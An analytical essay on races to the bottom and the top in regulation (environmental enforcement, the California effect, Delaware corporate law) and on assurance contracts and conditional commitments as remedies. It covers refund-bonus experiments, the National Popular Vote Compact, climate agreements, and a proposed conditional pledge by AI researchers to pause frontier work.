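The legal scholar Richard Revesz objected that lower standards are not always worse. A poor state may reasonably accept dirtier air in exchange for jobs, and competition could push it towards the balance its residents want. Peter Swire's reply, *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (1996), distinguishes in its title between standards falling and people becoming worse off. Revesz's argument depends on the same state getting both the jobs and the pollution. If the smoke drifts across the border,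 the state has a reason to be too lenient even if no factory threatens to leave.

Most of the tests look at how strictly states enforce federal law. If states are racing to the bottom, one that is stricter than its competitors should relax, but one that is already more lenient should not tighten up to match them. Responses in both directions would look more like imitation. The studies have given different answers:

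- Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, examined the enforcement of surface-mining rules and found the lopsided pattern. States adjusted when they were stricter than competing states in their region.
- Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, examined air, water and hazardous-waste enforcement from 1985 to 2000. States did respond to the states with which they competed for investment, but without that lopsidedness. In his doctoral thesis, Konisky reported that competition led some states to weaken their efforts and others to strengthen them.
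- Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, later examined surface mining and air pollution together over 35 years. This time they found the lopsided pattern, and for mining it was stronger under Republican presidents.

The last of these deserves the most weight, since it covers a much longer period and Konisky had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about some of the same regulation. But it is evidence only about enforcement. Federal law sets the standards, so states compete over how many inspectors to send and how often to penalize violations, which the public finds harder to follow than a change in the law. As with the tax base, competition seems to move to the less visible part of the policy.

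Some states have also passed "No More Stringent" laws, which forbid their environmental agencies to go beyond the federal minimum. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition between states helped to spread these laws.

### The California effect

Car exhaust rules in the United States moved toward the stricter standard. California set stricter limits than the federal government, other states copied them, and in 1990 Congress brought the national standard closer to California's. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995), and used the name for any case in which the strict rule of a large, rich market spreads to others.

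A carmaker cannot escape such a rule by moving its factory, because the rule applies to every car it sells in California, wherever the car is built. It can stop selling in California, build a separate car for that market, or sell the cleaner car everywhere. Suppose it sells a million cars a year, 100,000 of them in California, and a cleaner engine adds $100 to the cost of each car. Using the engine only in California costs $10 million plus the cost of maintaining two designs, while using it in every car costs $100 million. The single design is therefore cheaper only if maintaining two would cost more than $90 million. If other states copy the rule until it covers half of the company's sales, that threshold drops to $50 million. Each state that joins thus makes carmakers more likely to sell the cleaner car everywhere.

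Vogel also described a political effect. A company that has already paid to meet a strict rule benefits when its competitors have to meet it too. German carmakers sold many cars in the United States, so they had less to fear from strict European standards than French and Italian firms that sold mostly at home. Germany pushed for the stricter standards.

Trade can spread voluntary standards in a similar way. One example is ISO 14001, a standard for how companies manage their environmental impact. Saikawa's *Policy Diffusion of Automobile Emission Standards* cites Prakash and Potoski's finding that adoption of ISO 14001 rises in countries whose main export markets have adopted it.

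The California effect is much weaker for rules about how a factory operates. A clean steel mill and a dirty one can produce identical steel, so the buyer's government can't tell which mill made it by inspecting it at the border, and the owner can avoid its own government's rule by moving the mill. Federal law also helped California's car limits spread. States that wanted stricter limits than the federal ones could adopt California's but not write their own, so carmakers never faced fifty different standards.

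### Delaware

An American company can incorporate in any state, even one where it has no factory or office, and that state's law then governs the relationship between its managers and its shareholders. States charge fees for this, so they have a reason to compete for companies. New Jersey attracted companies in the 1890s with a permissive law, which Delaware tried to copy. New Jersey later tightened its rules with seven statutes under Governor Woodrow Wilson (encyclopedia article *Race to the bottom*), and Delaware took over much of the business.

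The law professor William Cary argued in 1974 that competition among states for incorporation fees harmed shareholders. Managers usually decide where to incorporate, so a state that wants the fees will write laws that please managers, for instance by making it harder to sue them. Cary wanted Congress to set national minimum standards.

Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that Cary had left out the stock market. If Delaware's law allowed managers to enrich themselves, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would find it more expensive to raise money, and their low share prices would make takeovers more likely, in which the managers could lose their jobs. Managers would therefore look for a state whose law investors liked. In 1985 Roberta Romano added that companies can trust Delaware to keep its law up to date because it depends on incorporation fees and would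 lose more than other states if companies left.

Romano also found that share prices rose, on average, when companies announced a move to a new state. This is fairly weak evidence against Cary, because companies often move as part of a larger plan, such as a series of acquisitions, and investors may be reacting to the plan. Robert Daines (2001) found that companies incorporated in Delaware were worth more than similar ones elsewhere over 1981 to 1996. Guhan Subramanian (2004) found that this advantage was confined to smaller companies and disappeared after 1996. Delaware law may have helped shareholders at times, but these results don't show that competition between states reliably helps them.

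Winter's argument is weakest on takeovers. The threat of a takeover is supposed to discipline managers, but managers can ask a state for a law that makes takeovers harder, and many states passed such laws in the 1980s. In Fluck and Mayer's model in *Race to the Top or Bottom?*, the outcome of competition between legal systems depends on who controls the decision to reincorporate. Cary and Winter in effect disagreed about who had that control, since Winter thought the stock market gave shareholders indirect control over a choice that managers formally make.

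### What decides the direction

How easily companies can move affects how strongly governments compete for them more than whether that competition raises or lowers standards. Companies can move reported profits and incorporations across a border with some paperwork, whereas a factory is expensive to move and a coal seam can't be moved at all, though the next investment can go to a different seam. The direction of the competition depends on what the person choosing the location wants, and on whether that person also bears the harm from a low standard. Low taxes attract profits because the company keeps the savings, but a strict company law might attract incorporations if shareholders have enough influence over the choice.

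For products, the customer chooses. In the two-firm prisoner's dilemma, a hasty firm always earned 1 more than a careful one. Suppose customers would pay a careful firm an extra 2, but only a fraction *f* of them can tell which firm is careful. Care then earns an extra 2*f*, so it is the better choice once more than half of the customers can tell. Each firm now has to raise its standard because its rival might. This is a race to the top, which has the same mechanism as a race to the bottom but rewards high standards. Independent testing and honest labels can start one by increasing *f*.

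Customers won't do this if the harm falls mainly on other people. The owner of a dirty car breathes very little of its exhaust, so even a fully informed buyer may refuse to pay for a cleaner engine. California needed a law to get cleaner cars sold. A race to the top can also go too far. If every state tightens its rules to push hazardous-waste sites into other states, there may be nowhere left to put the waste.

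*The Race to the Middle* (Magnuson 2015) argues that when states compete, their laws often drift towards an unremarkable middle rather than moving strongly towards the top or bottom. This is partly because companies like rules that are familiar and compatible with those of other states. States that stay in the mainstream also face less risk of federal intervention.

California could tighten its exhaust rules without waiting for other states because carmakers needed its customers. New Jersey lacked this leverage because companies incorporated there could move their incorporation to Delaware and keep all their customers. A state in New Jersey's position can raise its standards safely only if its competitors raise theirs at the same time.

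## Contracts that bind only when enough others sign

A state in New Jersey's position could pass a stricter company law that takes effect only once enough competing states have passed the same one. This would be an assurance contract, a pledge that takes effect only if a stated number of others also pledge, or if the pledges add up to a stated sum. There is usually a deadline, and if the pledges fall short by then, everyone who signed is released. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way, taking backers' money only if a project reaches its target.

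Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, uses the example of a town that needs a dike six feet high to hold back a river, where any lower dike is useless. Someone who helps when the others don't wastes effort worth 100. If everyone helps, each person gains 900, but someone who stays at home while the others build gains 950. Each person is therefore better off staying at home, whether or not the others build.

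The 50 is the gain from free riding, while the 100 is wasted effort, which discourages people even when there is nobody to free ride on. Tabarrok imagines a town where nobody would knowingly free ride but nobody knows this about their neighbours, so the dike could still go unbuilt.

The mayor can remove the fear of wasted effort by announcing that work will start only if enough volunteers turn up to finish the dike in time. A volunteer then loses nothing if too few come. People are still tempted to let the others do the work, since staying at home is worth 50 more if the others build. Conscience or the neighbours' disapproval might overcome this temptation, but purely self-interested people would still let the town flood.

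If the mayor instead requires a signature from everyone in town, one refusal stops the work, so nobody can free-ride. But anyone who expects someone else to refuse has no reason to sign. With 25 people, there are more than 33 million Nash equilibria, and the town builds the dike in only one of them. If signing takes even a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, only two equilibria remain, as in the stag hunt: everybody signs or nobody does.

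### Paying people to sign

Tabarrok's solution was to pay signers if the contract fails. He called this a dominant assurance contract because it can make signing the dominant choice. Suppose ten firms would each gain 10 if a safety measure took effect, and each signer would then bear a cost of 6. A promoter promises to pay each signer 1 if too few firms sign.

| Firms needed | Other firms that sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from staying out |
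|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | All nine | 4 | 0 |
| All ten | Eight or fewer | 1 | 0 |
| Eight | Eight or nine | 4 | 10 |
| Eight | Exactly seven | 4 | 0 |
| Eight | Six or fewer | 1 | 0 |

If the contract requires all ten firms to sign, each firm does better by signing, whatever it expects the others to do. Even a firm that expects the contract to fail will sign, to collect the bonus. All ten therefore sign, and the promoter never has to pay the bonus. Tabarrok compares this to a guarantee for bank deposits, which prevents a run on the bank and so never has to be paid.

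If eight signatures are enough, a firm that expects eight others to sign gets 10 by staying out and 4 by signing. Tabarrok showed that the measure still takes effect in every equilibrium in which no firm randomizes. Exactly eight firms sign, and the contract would fail if any of them withdrew. But there are 45 possible groups of eight, and every firm would rather be one of the two left out.

If the firms can't agree on who signs, each may in effect decide at random. Without a bonus, signing and staying out pay equally well when each firm signs with a probability of 68 per cent, and the contract then succeeds only 34 per cent of the time. With a bonus of 1, that probability rises to 74 per cent and the contract succeeds 48 per cent of the time. The promoter then pays out about 3.2 per attempt on average.

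Signing can also be the dominant strategy at any threshold if only signers benefit. If eight subscribers are enough to build a bridge but only subscribers may cross it, a firm that stays out gets 0 instead of 10. In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok suggested that such contracts could pay for bridges, harbours and canals, though he acknowledged that fleets and armies might need different institutions. But most of the benefit of ending a race also reaches firms that didn't sign. A contract could reserve some benefits for signers, such as shared test results or a safety label, but these would have to be worth more than the cost a firm avoids by staying out.

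The promoter in Tabarrok's model is an entrepreneur who charges the signers if the contract succeeds and bears the loss if it fails. A safety agreement between rivals has no obvious seller, so a trade association, a foundation or a government might have to put up the money. If the contract needs ten firms and only nine sign, the backer owes the signers a total of 9 and gets nothing in return.

This can happen even if nobody makes a mistake. A firm that would gain only 5 from the measure loses 1 if the contract succeeds, so it refuses if it expects the other nine to sign. Tabarrok also analysed a promoter who knows only how people's valuations are distributed. If these are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the group is large and the good costs nothing to produce, the promoter earns the most by requiring about half of the group to sign, and the contract then fails half the time.

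A bonus can also be too generous. If it were 5, the ten firms could agree that one would refuse to sign, so that the other nine collected 45 from the promoter. The ten could then share the 45, which is more than the 40 they would gain from the measure. In *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, Zubrickas (2014) proposed a bonus proportional to each person's pledge, for cases where people choose how much to give. According to *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017), a group using this version always funds the good in equilibrium as long as the total set aside for bonuses is no more than the good's net value.

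### What happens when people play for money

Refunds may not achieve much without a bonus. In *No Refund, No Problem*, Jacobson and Spraggon (2025) found that automatic refunds after a failure raised average contributions only slightly compared with no refunds. Their game paid a return on every contribution, even if the threshold wasn't met, so people had less to lose from a failed campaign than Tabarrok's dike builders.

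Bonuses seem to do more. In the first experiment on refund bonuses, Cason and Zubrickas found that people responded to the incentives broadly as the theory predicted, though with systematic deviations. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, then tested whether the timing of the bonus matters. Groups of ten students saw two projects at a time, each of which needed 300 experimental dollars. A project was worth between 20 and 100 to each student and about 600 to the whole group, but students knew only their own figure. For two minutes they could pledge as often as they liked, and everyone saw each pledge immediately. If a project missed its target, all pledges were refunded. Some projects added a 20 per cent bonus to every refunded pledge, and others added it only to those made in the first minute.

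| | No bonus | Bonus at any time | Bonus in first minute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall of failed projects | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average pledged by half-time | 164 | 165 | 234 |
| Average bonus paid per project | none | 21 | 13 |
| Promoter's average return if the project cost 273 | 15.4 | 3.1 | 16.4 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate. The difference between 60.5 and 67.0 per cent could be due to chance, but the early bonus was clearly cheaper. It roughly paid for itself at a 10 per cent markup, because the extra successes covered the cost of the failures. The bonus that ran for the full two minutes left the promoter with much less money than offering no bonus.

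Without a bonus, students who saw little giving in the first minute were less likely to give in the second, so projects that started slowly had trouble recovering. When the bonus ran throughout, students kept pledging but waited for one another. Most of these projects reached a point where one student could profitably have covered the remaining shortfall, but half of those got there only in the last ten seconds, and some then ran out of time. With the early bonus, the typical project reached that point after 58 seconds.

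Every project in this experiment was worth more than it cost, so the results can't show whether bonuses would also help to fund bad projects. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, tested this with 168 participants. A project went ahead only if two investors both backed it, and only the promoter knew for certain when it was good. Promoters offered a bonus on 70 per cent of good projects and 31 per cent of bad ones, because they were more likely to have to pay it on a bad project. Good projects won funding 46 per cent of the time when promoters chose whether to offer a bonus, and 17.5 per cent when bonuses were assigned at random. Bad projects won funding about 13 per cent of the time in both cases. A bonus on a safety agreement might be informative in the same way, since a backer who risks its own money presumably expects enough firms to sign.

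The newest trial most closely resembles the contract that needs eight out of ten firms. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment by the same three economists on the holdout problem, in which a buyer needs several owners to sell and an owner who refuses can earn more than those who agree. By the second half of the sessions, owners promised a bonus if the deal failed made 35 per cent more sales, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often. Bonuses can therefore help even where signing is not the dominant choice.

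Tabarrok and Zubrickas, who devised the bonuses, took part in most of these experiments, so independent replications would be valuable. The stakes were also small. In Tabarrok's theory, a tiny bonus is enough if everyone must sign and everyone gains, but larger bonuses worked better in the laboratory. When Cason and colleagues halved the early bonus to 10 per cent, the success rate was only 49 per cent. A company deciding whether to delay a valuable product might want a bonus far larger than any backer would risk.

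### The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact

Several American states have signed an assurance contract about how to elect the president. A candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes, and nearly every state gives all its votes to whoever wins that state. States adopted this rule partly because others had. In 1800, Thomas Jefferson wrote that choosing electors by district would be best if every state did it, but that it was folly for only some to do it. Virginia switched to winner-take-all that year.

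Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each member promises to give its electoral votes to the candidate with the most votes nationwide. A state that did this alone would give up its own voters' choice without ensuring that the national winner became president. The promise therefore takes effect only when the members together have at least 270 electoral votes. Maryland joined first, in 2007. When Maine joined in April 2024, the members were 17 states and the District of Columbia, and their 209 electoral votes were 61 short of the threshold.

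Free riding is not much of a problem here, because a state gains no advantage by staying out. Once the members have 270 electoral votes, they decide the election whatever the other states do. The obstacle is that some states prefer the present system, which gives closely contested states most of the candidates' attention. Every jurisdiction that had joined by 2024 leaned Democratic.

Members may also regret joining. If the compact had been in force in 2024, California would have had to give its 54 electoral votes to Donald Trump, who won nationally but lost California by a wide margin. A state can leave by repealing its law, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a presidential term takes effect only after the next president has qualified for office. That period begins on 20 July, before the election, so a state can't wait for the result and then leave. It could still leave in June because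 of the polls, and if that left the members with fewer than 270 electoral votes, the compact would not apply to that election. Lawyers also disagree about whether the compact needs the consent of Congress.

### A conditional walkout by AI researchers

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the online forum LessWrong in May 2026, proposes an assurance contract among employees. Researchers would pledge to stop work on advancing AI for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at each of the companies with the most capable models made the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The author hoped this would slow the race for a while and draw governments' attention.

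The proposal leaves *N* and *K* open and suggests seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Before anyone collects signatures, a survey would ask employees whether they would sign any version of the pledge.

Requiring *N* signatures at every company means that no group of researchers stops work while its rivals carry on. But with *N* set at 100, the contract would bind no one if six companies had thousands of signatures and the seventh had 99. Researchers can also decline to sign and hope that 100 of their colleagues will. A fixed number is also a larger share of a small company's researchers than of a large one's. A percentage would be fairer, but the organizers would need to know how many researchers each company employs.

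Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked. The organizers would keep the names secret until the pledge took effect, and would publish only a tally for each company, labelled "Org. A", "Org. B" and so on. The author had no way to check where people work without alerting their employers, and doubted that there was any "zero-risk way to authenticate a work email address". Weak checks would let outsiders add false signatures. A leak would expose signers to punishment before they had achieved anything.

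Once the pledge took effect, the names would become public. Signers could lose their jobs, and those in the United States on H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers in China might also face scrutiny from their government. Signing together doesn't stop an employer from punishing everyone who signed, though a company that dismissed hundreds of researchers would slow itself down further. Some researchers are willing to be identified, and OpenAI staff were among those who signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But signing a petition is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work for months.

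The proposal would not force any signer to walk out. The author also wanted people to be able to revoke the pledge if their circumstances changed, and thought they should revoke it if they left the company. Since signers could watch the tallies, anyone who had signed only to make a point could withdraw as the numbers approached *N*. Adding the compact's freeze on late withdrawals would help, perhaps starting when every company was within a few signatures of the threshold.

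A commenter suggested that progress might depend more on computing resources than on researchers, in which case a walkout would do little. The author thought a walkout would still slow the companies down, but agreed that researchers might be running out of time to have a major effect. The author also argued that a pledge that never took effect would still be useful, because it would show that researchers were reluctant to act and so weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself. That seems doubtful, because people might not sign either because they feared a leak or because they weren't worried about their work, and the tally wouldn't show which.

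### Choosing the terms

The lowest sensible threshold is the smallest group whose members would be better off restraining themselves even if no one else did. A higher threshold leaves less room for free riders but gives more power to whoever signs last. If all ten firms in the earlier example must sign, the tenth can wait for the other nine and then demand payment for its signature. Without a bonus, the other nine each gain 4 if the tenth signs, so it could demand up to 36. With a bonus of 1, they each gain only 3 more if the contract succeeds than if it fails, so the limit falls to 27. Signers could also promise to do more as others join, instead of relying on a single threshold.

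Counting signers works only if they are roughly alike, since eight firms out of ten may not include the two that matter most. The compact deals with this by counting electoral votes instead of states. Who has to join an AI pause also depends on how long it lasts. The same commenter on the walkout proposal guessed that the companies he trusted least were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need people from xAI to take part. A pause of a few weeks might not need them, because xAI would still be behind when it ended.

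Publishing the tally can encourage people to sign, but in Cason and colleagues' experiment a visibly slow start discouraged later pledges when there was no bonus. Organizers could avoid this by collecting some signatures privately first. Benjamin Franklin, whom Cason and colleagues quote, advised fundraisers to begin with people who were sure to give and then show the list to those who might. Showing the list requires early signers who don't mind being named. If they do mind, organizers can publish only the number, but everyone then has to trust them to count honestly and keep the list safe.

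A contract that pays a bonus if it fails needs a deadline, because without one it never fails and the promoter never has to pay. The compact has no deadline, so Maryland's 2007 decision to join still counts towards the 270. That is reasonable for a law that the state can repeal. AI changes much faster, and a researcher who signed a year ago may have changed jobs or changed their mind. If signatures expired after six months unless renewed, the tally would stay up to date, and organizers could be stricter about withdrawals in between.

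## Promises that depend on what others do

A conditional commitment is a binding promise whose size or existence depends on what others do. The simplest kind is an assurance contract. An assurance contract with a single threshold is all or nothing, but companies and governments can usually adjust how much they do, and many would do more if their rivals did.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, sort commitments into a grid, by whether one party makes the commitment or several make it jointly, and by whether it has conditions. For two firms deciding whether to finish their safety tests, the grid might look like this:

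| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| One firm alone | "We will finish our tests." | "We will finish our tests if you finish yours." |
| Both firms jointly | Each agrees to test for ten weeks | Each agrees to test for as long as the other does, up to ten weeks |

In the prisoner's dilemma between the two firms, each earned 3 if both were careful and 1 if both rushed, while a firm that rushed alone earned 4 and its careful rival earned 0. Suppose firm A binds itself to be careful whatever B does. Firm B then earns 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful, so it rushes and A gets 0. Now suppose A binds itself to be careful if B is careful and to rush if B rushes. B can no longer rush alone, so it earns 3 by being careful and only 1 by rushing. Both firms are therefore careful, without anyone having to collect a fine.

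This works only if B believes the promise and A can see what B is doing in time to respond. Boadway, Song and Tremblay analysed such promises in *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods* (2006), where some players announce contributions that may depend on what the others give later. They worked out the results under several assumptions about how firmly players can commit, since a promise that A could quietly drop would not change B's choice.

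Another difficulty arises if B makes the same promise to A. Both firms keep their word if both are careful, but also if both rush. Two conditional promises can therefore leave both firms still rushing, unless they have agreed on a rule for choosing between the outcomes that satisfy both promises.

### Working out who owes what

*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a rule. Each party submits a schedule of how much it will give for each level of giving by the others. The schedule can have any shape, as long as the party never offers less when the others give more. The rule finds the largest set of contributions consistent with every schedule, and each party then owes its share.

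A short procedure finds that set:

1. Assume that every party gives the most it has offered.
2. Check each party's condition against what the others would give, and cut its contribution if the condition fails.
3. Repeat the check with the new numbers until nothing changes.

Suppose A will give 10 if the other two parties give at least 15 in total, and otherwise nothing. B will give 10 if the others give at least 10, and otherwise 5. C will give 8 if the others give at least 12, and otherwise nothing. If they give their highest offers of 10, 10 and 8, A and B would each see 18 from the others, and C would see 20. Every condition holds, so the procedure stops at once.

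If C raises its condition from 12 to 25, the deal falls apart:

| | A | B | C | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 8 | C sees only 20, so it drops out |
| Round 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | A sees only 10, so it drops out |
| Round 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | B sees nothing, so it falls back to 5 |
| Round 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Nothing changes |

C had asked for more than A and B had offered together, and the group lost 23 of the 28 units because of this mistake. C could have protected itself by adding a second, smaller offer, such as 5 if the others give at least 12. The procedure would then have reduced C's contribution to 5, which would still have met A's requirement of 15, and A, B and C would have given 10, 10 and 5.

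The result depends on the procedure starting from the top. Under the original schedules, contributions of 0, 5 and 0 are also consistent with everyone's promises, and a procedure that started from zero and worked upwards would have stopped there. Starting from the top does not force anyone to give more than they offered, because each party set its own terms.

Heitzig and colleagues suggest that countries could make conditional promises through their own laws, much as American states have done with the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. In their example, country A passes a law to cut one gigatonne of carbon for every two cut worldwide, up to 10 a year. Countries B, C and D each pass a law to cut 8 gigatonnes if the world cuts at least 30. Together, the four laws require cuts of 34 gigatonnes, and they take effect without a treaty. If B repealed its law, the total would drop to 26, so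 C's and D's conditions would fail and A would have no cuts to match. B would avoid cutting 8 gigatonnes but lose the benefit of the other countries' 26.

The promises can concern different things. In *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments*, Heitzig (2025) reconstructs the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where the leaders of seven rich countries traded concessions on oil, tariffs and growth. Eight promises would have produced the same package. The United States would reduce its oil imports if France cut tariffs, France would cut them if Germany raised its growth, Germany would do so if Britain cut tariffs, and so on through Japan and Canada back to the United States. Only two of the eight promises were unconditional, and only those two would have survived if any country had backed out. Governments can't guarantee growth, though, so if one country missed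 its target through bad luck, all the others could be released from their conditional promises.

### What the parties would promise

A rule for combining promises doesn't guarantee that anyone will make generous ones. If everyone else offers nothing, no party gains by offering something, so the original failure remains a Nash equilibrium. Heitzig proves that any outcome is an equilibrium if it leaves every party at least as well off as having no deal.

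His main result uses a stronger test, in which groups can change their promises together. An outcome passes exactly when it is in the core, meaning that no group could do better by leaving and cooperating among themselves while everyone else gave only what they would have given without a deal. In many problems of this kind the core contains at least one outcome, and every outcome in it is efficient, in that no other would suit all the parties better.

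The best outcome for the group as a whole may still be out of reach. Heitzig gives an example of three countries that differ in how much climate damage they suffer and how cheaply they can cut emissions. The country that suffers least can also cut most cheaply. To maximize the total benefit, it would have to make 9 of the 20.25 units of cuts, which would leave it with a payoff of 0, compared with 5.5 without a deal. It would refuse unless the other two paid it or offered it something else it wanted. The schedules allow this because they can cover money as well as emissions.

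The parties may find a good outcome without negotiating. If they start with no promises and take turns, one round is enough to reach the core, provided that each party picks its favourite outcome from those the others' offers allow, then promises as much as it can without ending up worse off than that. Heitzig admits this is a little unrealistic, because those who go early will later see they could have offered less and still got a deal. When he simulated stingier countries, with one of them revising its law each year, most runs were close to the core after 30 years. That delay may be tolerable for climate policy, but a race between AI developers could be over long before then.

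### Trials with software and with people

Heitzig and colleagues entered their rule in AI for Global Climate Cooperation, a competition in which software agents represent regions of the world and learn to negotiate by trial and error. In each five-year period, every region submitted offers covering emissions, consumption and tariffs. The results were "promising but mixed and somewhat inconclusive", and the team chose not to rely on them.

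Heitzig and colleagues also tried the competition's learning method on a much simpler game with two regions. Without negotiation, each region would cut its emissions by 30 per cent, for a combined payoff of 1.442. The best outcome was a 60 per cent cut by each, for a payoff of 1.496, and they could have achieved it with a single promise each ("60 per cent if the average is 60 per cent"). The agents reached about 1.47, roughly half of the possible gain. Heitzig and colleagues blamed the learning method, which seems reasonable given how easy the game was, but if so, we can learn little about the rule itself from the competition. Their simulations also assumed that every region kept its promises.

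People did better in the experiment reported in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015), which put 195 participants, mostly students, into groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, a player could keep 10 points or put them into a common project that gave 6 points to every member of the group. Contributing therefore meant a net loss of 4 points for the player, but if all five contributed, they earned 30 each instead of 10.

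In some groups, players chose whether to contribute. In the others, each player said how many others had to contribute for them to do so, from none to four, or refused to contribute. The computer then picked the largest set of players whose conditions were all met. For example, if three players each required two other contributors, one required four and one refused, the first three contributed.

| Average contribution rate, last ten rounds | Simple choice | Conditional promises |
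|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains from the project, and knows it | 60% | 93% |
| Each player has a one in five chance of gaining nothing | 53% | 81% |

The second row counts only players who stood to gain. Contributions under the two systems were similar in the early rounds but later declined in the groups without conditions, as they usually do in such experiments. Conditional promises stopped the decline because a player who withdrew from a settled group usually brought down the whole arrangement. When players were unsure about each other, however, cooperation fell sharply in the last rounds because some tried to free-ride and caused such a collapse.

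A settled group did not always include everyone. If four players each promised to contribute only if three others did, the fifth could refuse and earn 34 points while they earned 24. The four had no good way to bring the fifth in, because requiring four others to contribute would have risked their own deal. In the published version of this work, *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) count such an outcome as efficient because any change would hurt someone, though the group's total earnings would be higher if all five contributed.

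The advantage over a fixed threshold is that nobody has to choose the number beforehand. Reischmann (2015) points out in *Essays on the Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision* that an organizer who doesn't know what people want may set the threshold too high and get nothing. Here the players' promises set the threshold, and it can change from round to round.

Later results are more mixed. Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022), in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, let players choose how much to give. When players knew each other's circumstances, almost 80 per cent of outcomes were efficient and contributions were higher than in the simple game, but the simple game did equally well when they didn't. This is a serious limitation because rival firms seldom know what restraint would cost each other.

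*Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler 2026) reports that another team has since found that the mechanism works in groups of up to 15. Oechssler also helped organize a fundraiser for Ukraine in which each person promised to give some number of euros if at least that many people promised at least as much. Someone who offered €50, for example, would pay only if at least 50 people offered €50 or more. The fundraiser raised over €60,000, but there was no ordinary appeal to compare it with, so nobody knows how much the condition added. In all the laboratory games, the computer carried out the promises, so players didn't have to worry that others would break them.

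### Why agreements may stay small

The economist Scott Barrett reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). A self-enforcing agreement has no outside power to enforce it, and holds because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett found that such agreements either attract few members or attract many but achieve little beyond what those members would have done anyway.

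Suppose ten countries each gain 1 from every unit of pollution that any of them cuts, and a country that cuts *q* units pays *q*²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because any further unit costs it more than it gains. If all ten do this, each gets 9.5, whereas each would get 50 if they all cut 10 units. Now suppose some countries form an agreement and choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group, while each outsider keeps cutting 1 unit.

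| Members | Each member cuts | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

With these payoffs, no agreement of more than three members is stable, even if there are a hundred countries. A fourth member would do better outside, where it could benefit from the others' cuts while making hardly any of its own. Other payoffs allow larger agreements, but Barrett found that agreements are large only where full cooperation would add little to what countries do separately. In later work he described a similar choice between a demanding treaty with few members and a weak one that nearly everyone signs.

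The result depends on what the others do when a member leaves. In the last row of the table, the nine remaining countries go on cooperating and cut 9 units each, because that gives each of them 41.5 instead of the 9.5 they would get if the agreement ended. A member that expects this will leave. Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens (1997) assumed instead that the remaining countries would go back to acting separately. The leaver would then get 9.5 instead of 50, so it would do better to stay. Heitzig's core rests on a similar assumption, which is why he and Barrett reach opposite conclusions from much the same problem.

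Conditional laws are meant to make that assumption true. If each country's law requires a cut of 10 when the others cut 10 each, and a cut of 1 otherwise, one departure automatically ends everyone's extra cuts. But the remaining nine would each gain 32 by amending their laws to carry on without the tenth, and a country thinking of leaving would expect them to do so. Heitzig and colleagues see an advantage in letting a country in recession revise its own schedule, with the other countries' obligations adjusting automatically. The same freedom would make the threat to end the extra cuts less believable, so the laws would have to be hard to amend, at least in the months after a country leaves.

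Another reply is to make outsiders lose something else, such as trade. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, and Barrett considers this an important reason for its success. But Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, argue that linking trade to a shared good creates, at best, a game in which countries could coordinate on either cooperation or failure. In their experiment, the link helped or hurt depending on how much the players stood to gain from trade. Casari and Tavoni (2024), in *Climate clubs in the laboratory*, tested a version of the climate club proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, which would put tariffs on outsiders. The club increased cooperation but not the players' total gains.

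Promises without such penalties may do even less. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* reports this result from a test of several well-known ways of encouraging cooperation, including climate pledges. Barrett's arithmetic is less discouraging for an industry with only a few serious competitors than it is for the climate. An agreement of three members is a failure among 190 countries, but it might cover most of a race between a handful of firms. A rival firm outside the agreement might respond by speeding up, though, unlike the countries in the table, and that would make the numbers worse.

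### When nobody knows where the danger starts

If catastrophe strikes when contributions fall below a definite threshold, the danger can deter countries from breaking their promises, as a penalty would. Suppose ten countries can each contribute up to 20 units at a cost of 1 per unit, and each loses 30 in a catastrophe unless their contributions total at least 150. A country that expects the other nine to give 15 each will also give 15, because giving less would save it at most 15 but lose it 30. If it expects the others to give nothing, it will give nothing too, because it can't reach 150 alone. This makes the game a stag hunt, and a conversation may be enough to get everyone to give 15.

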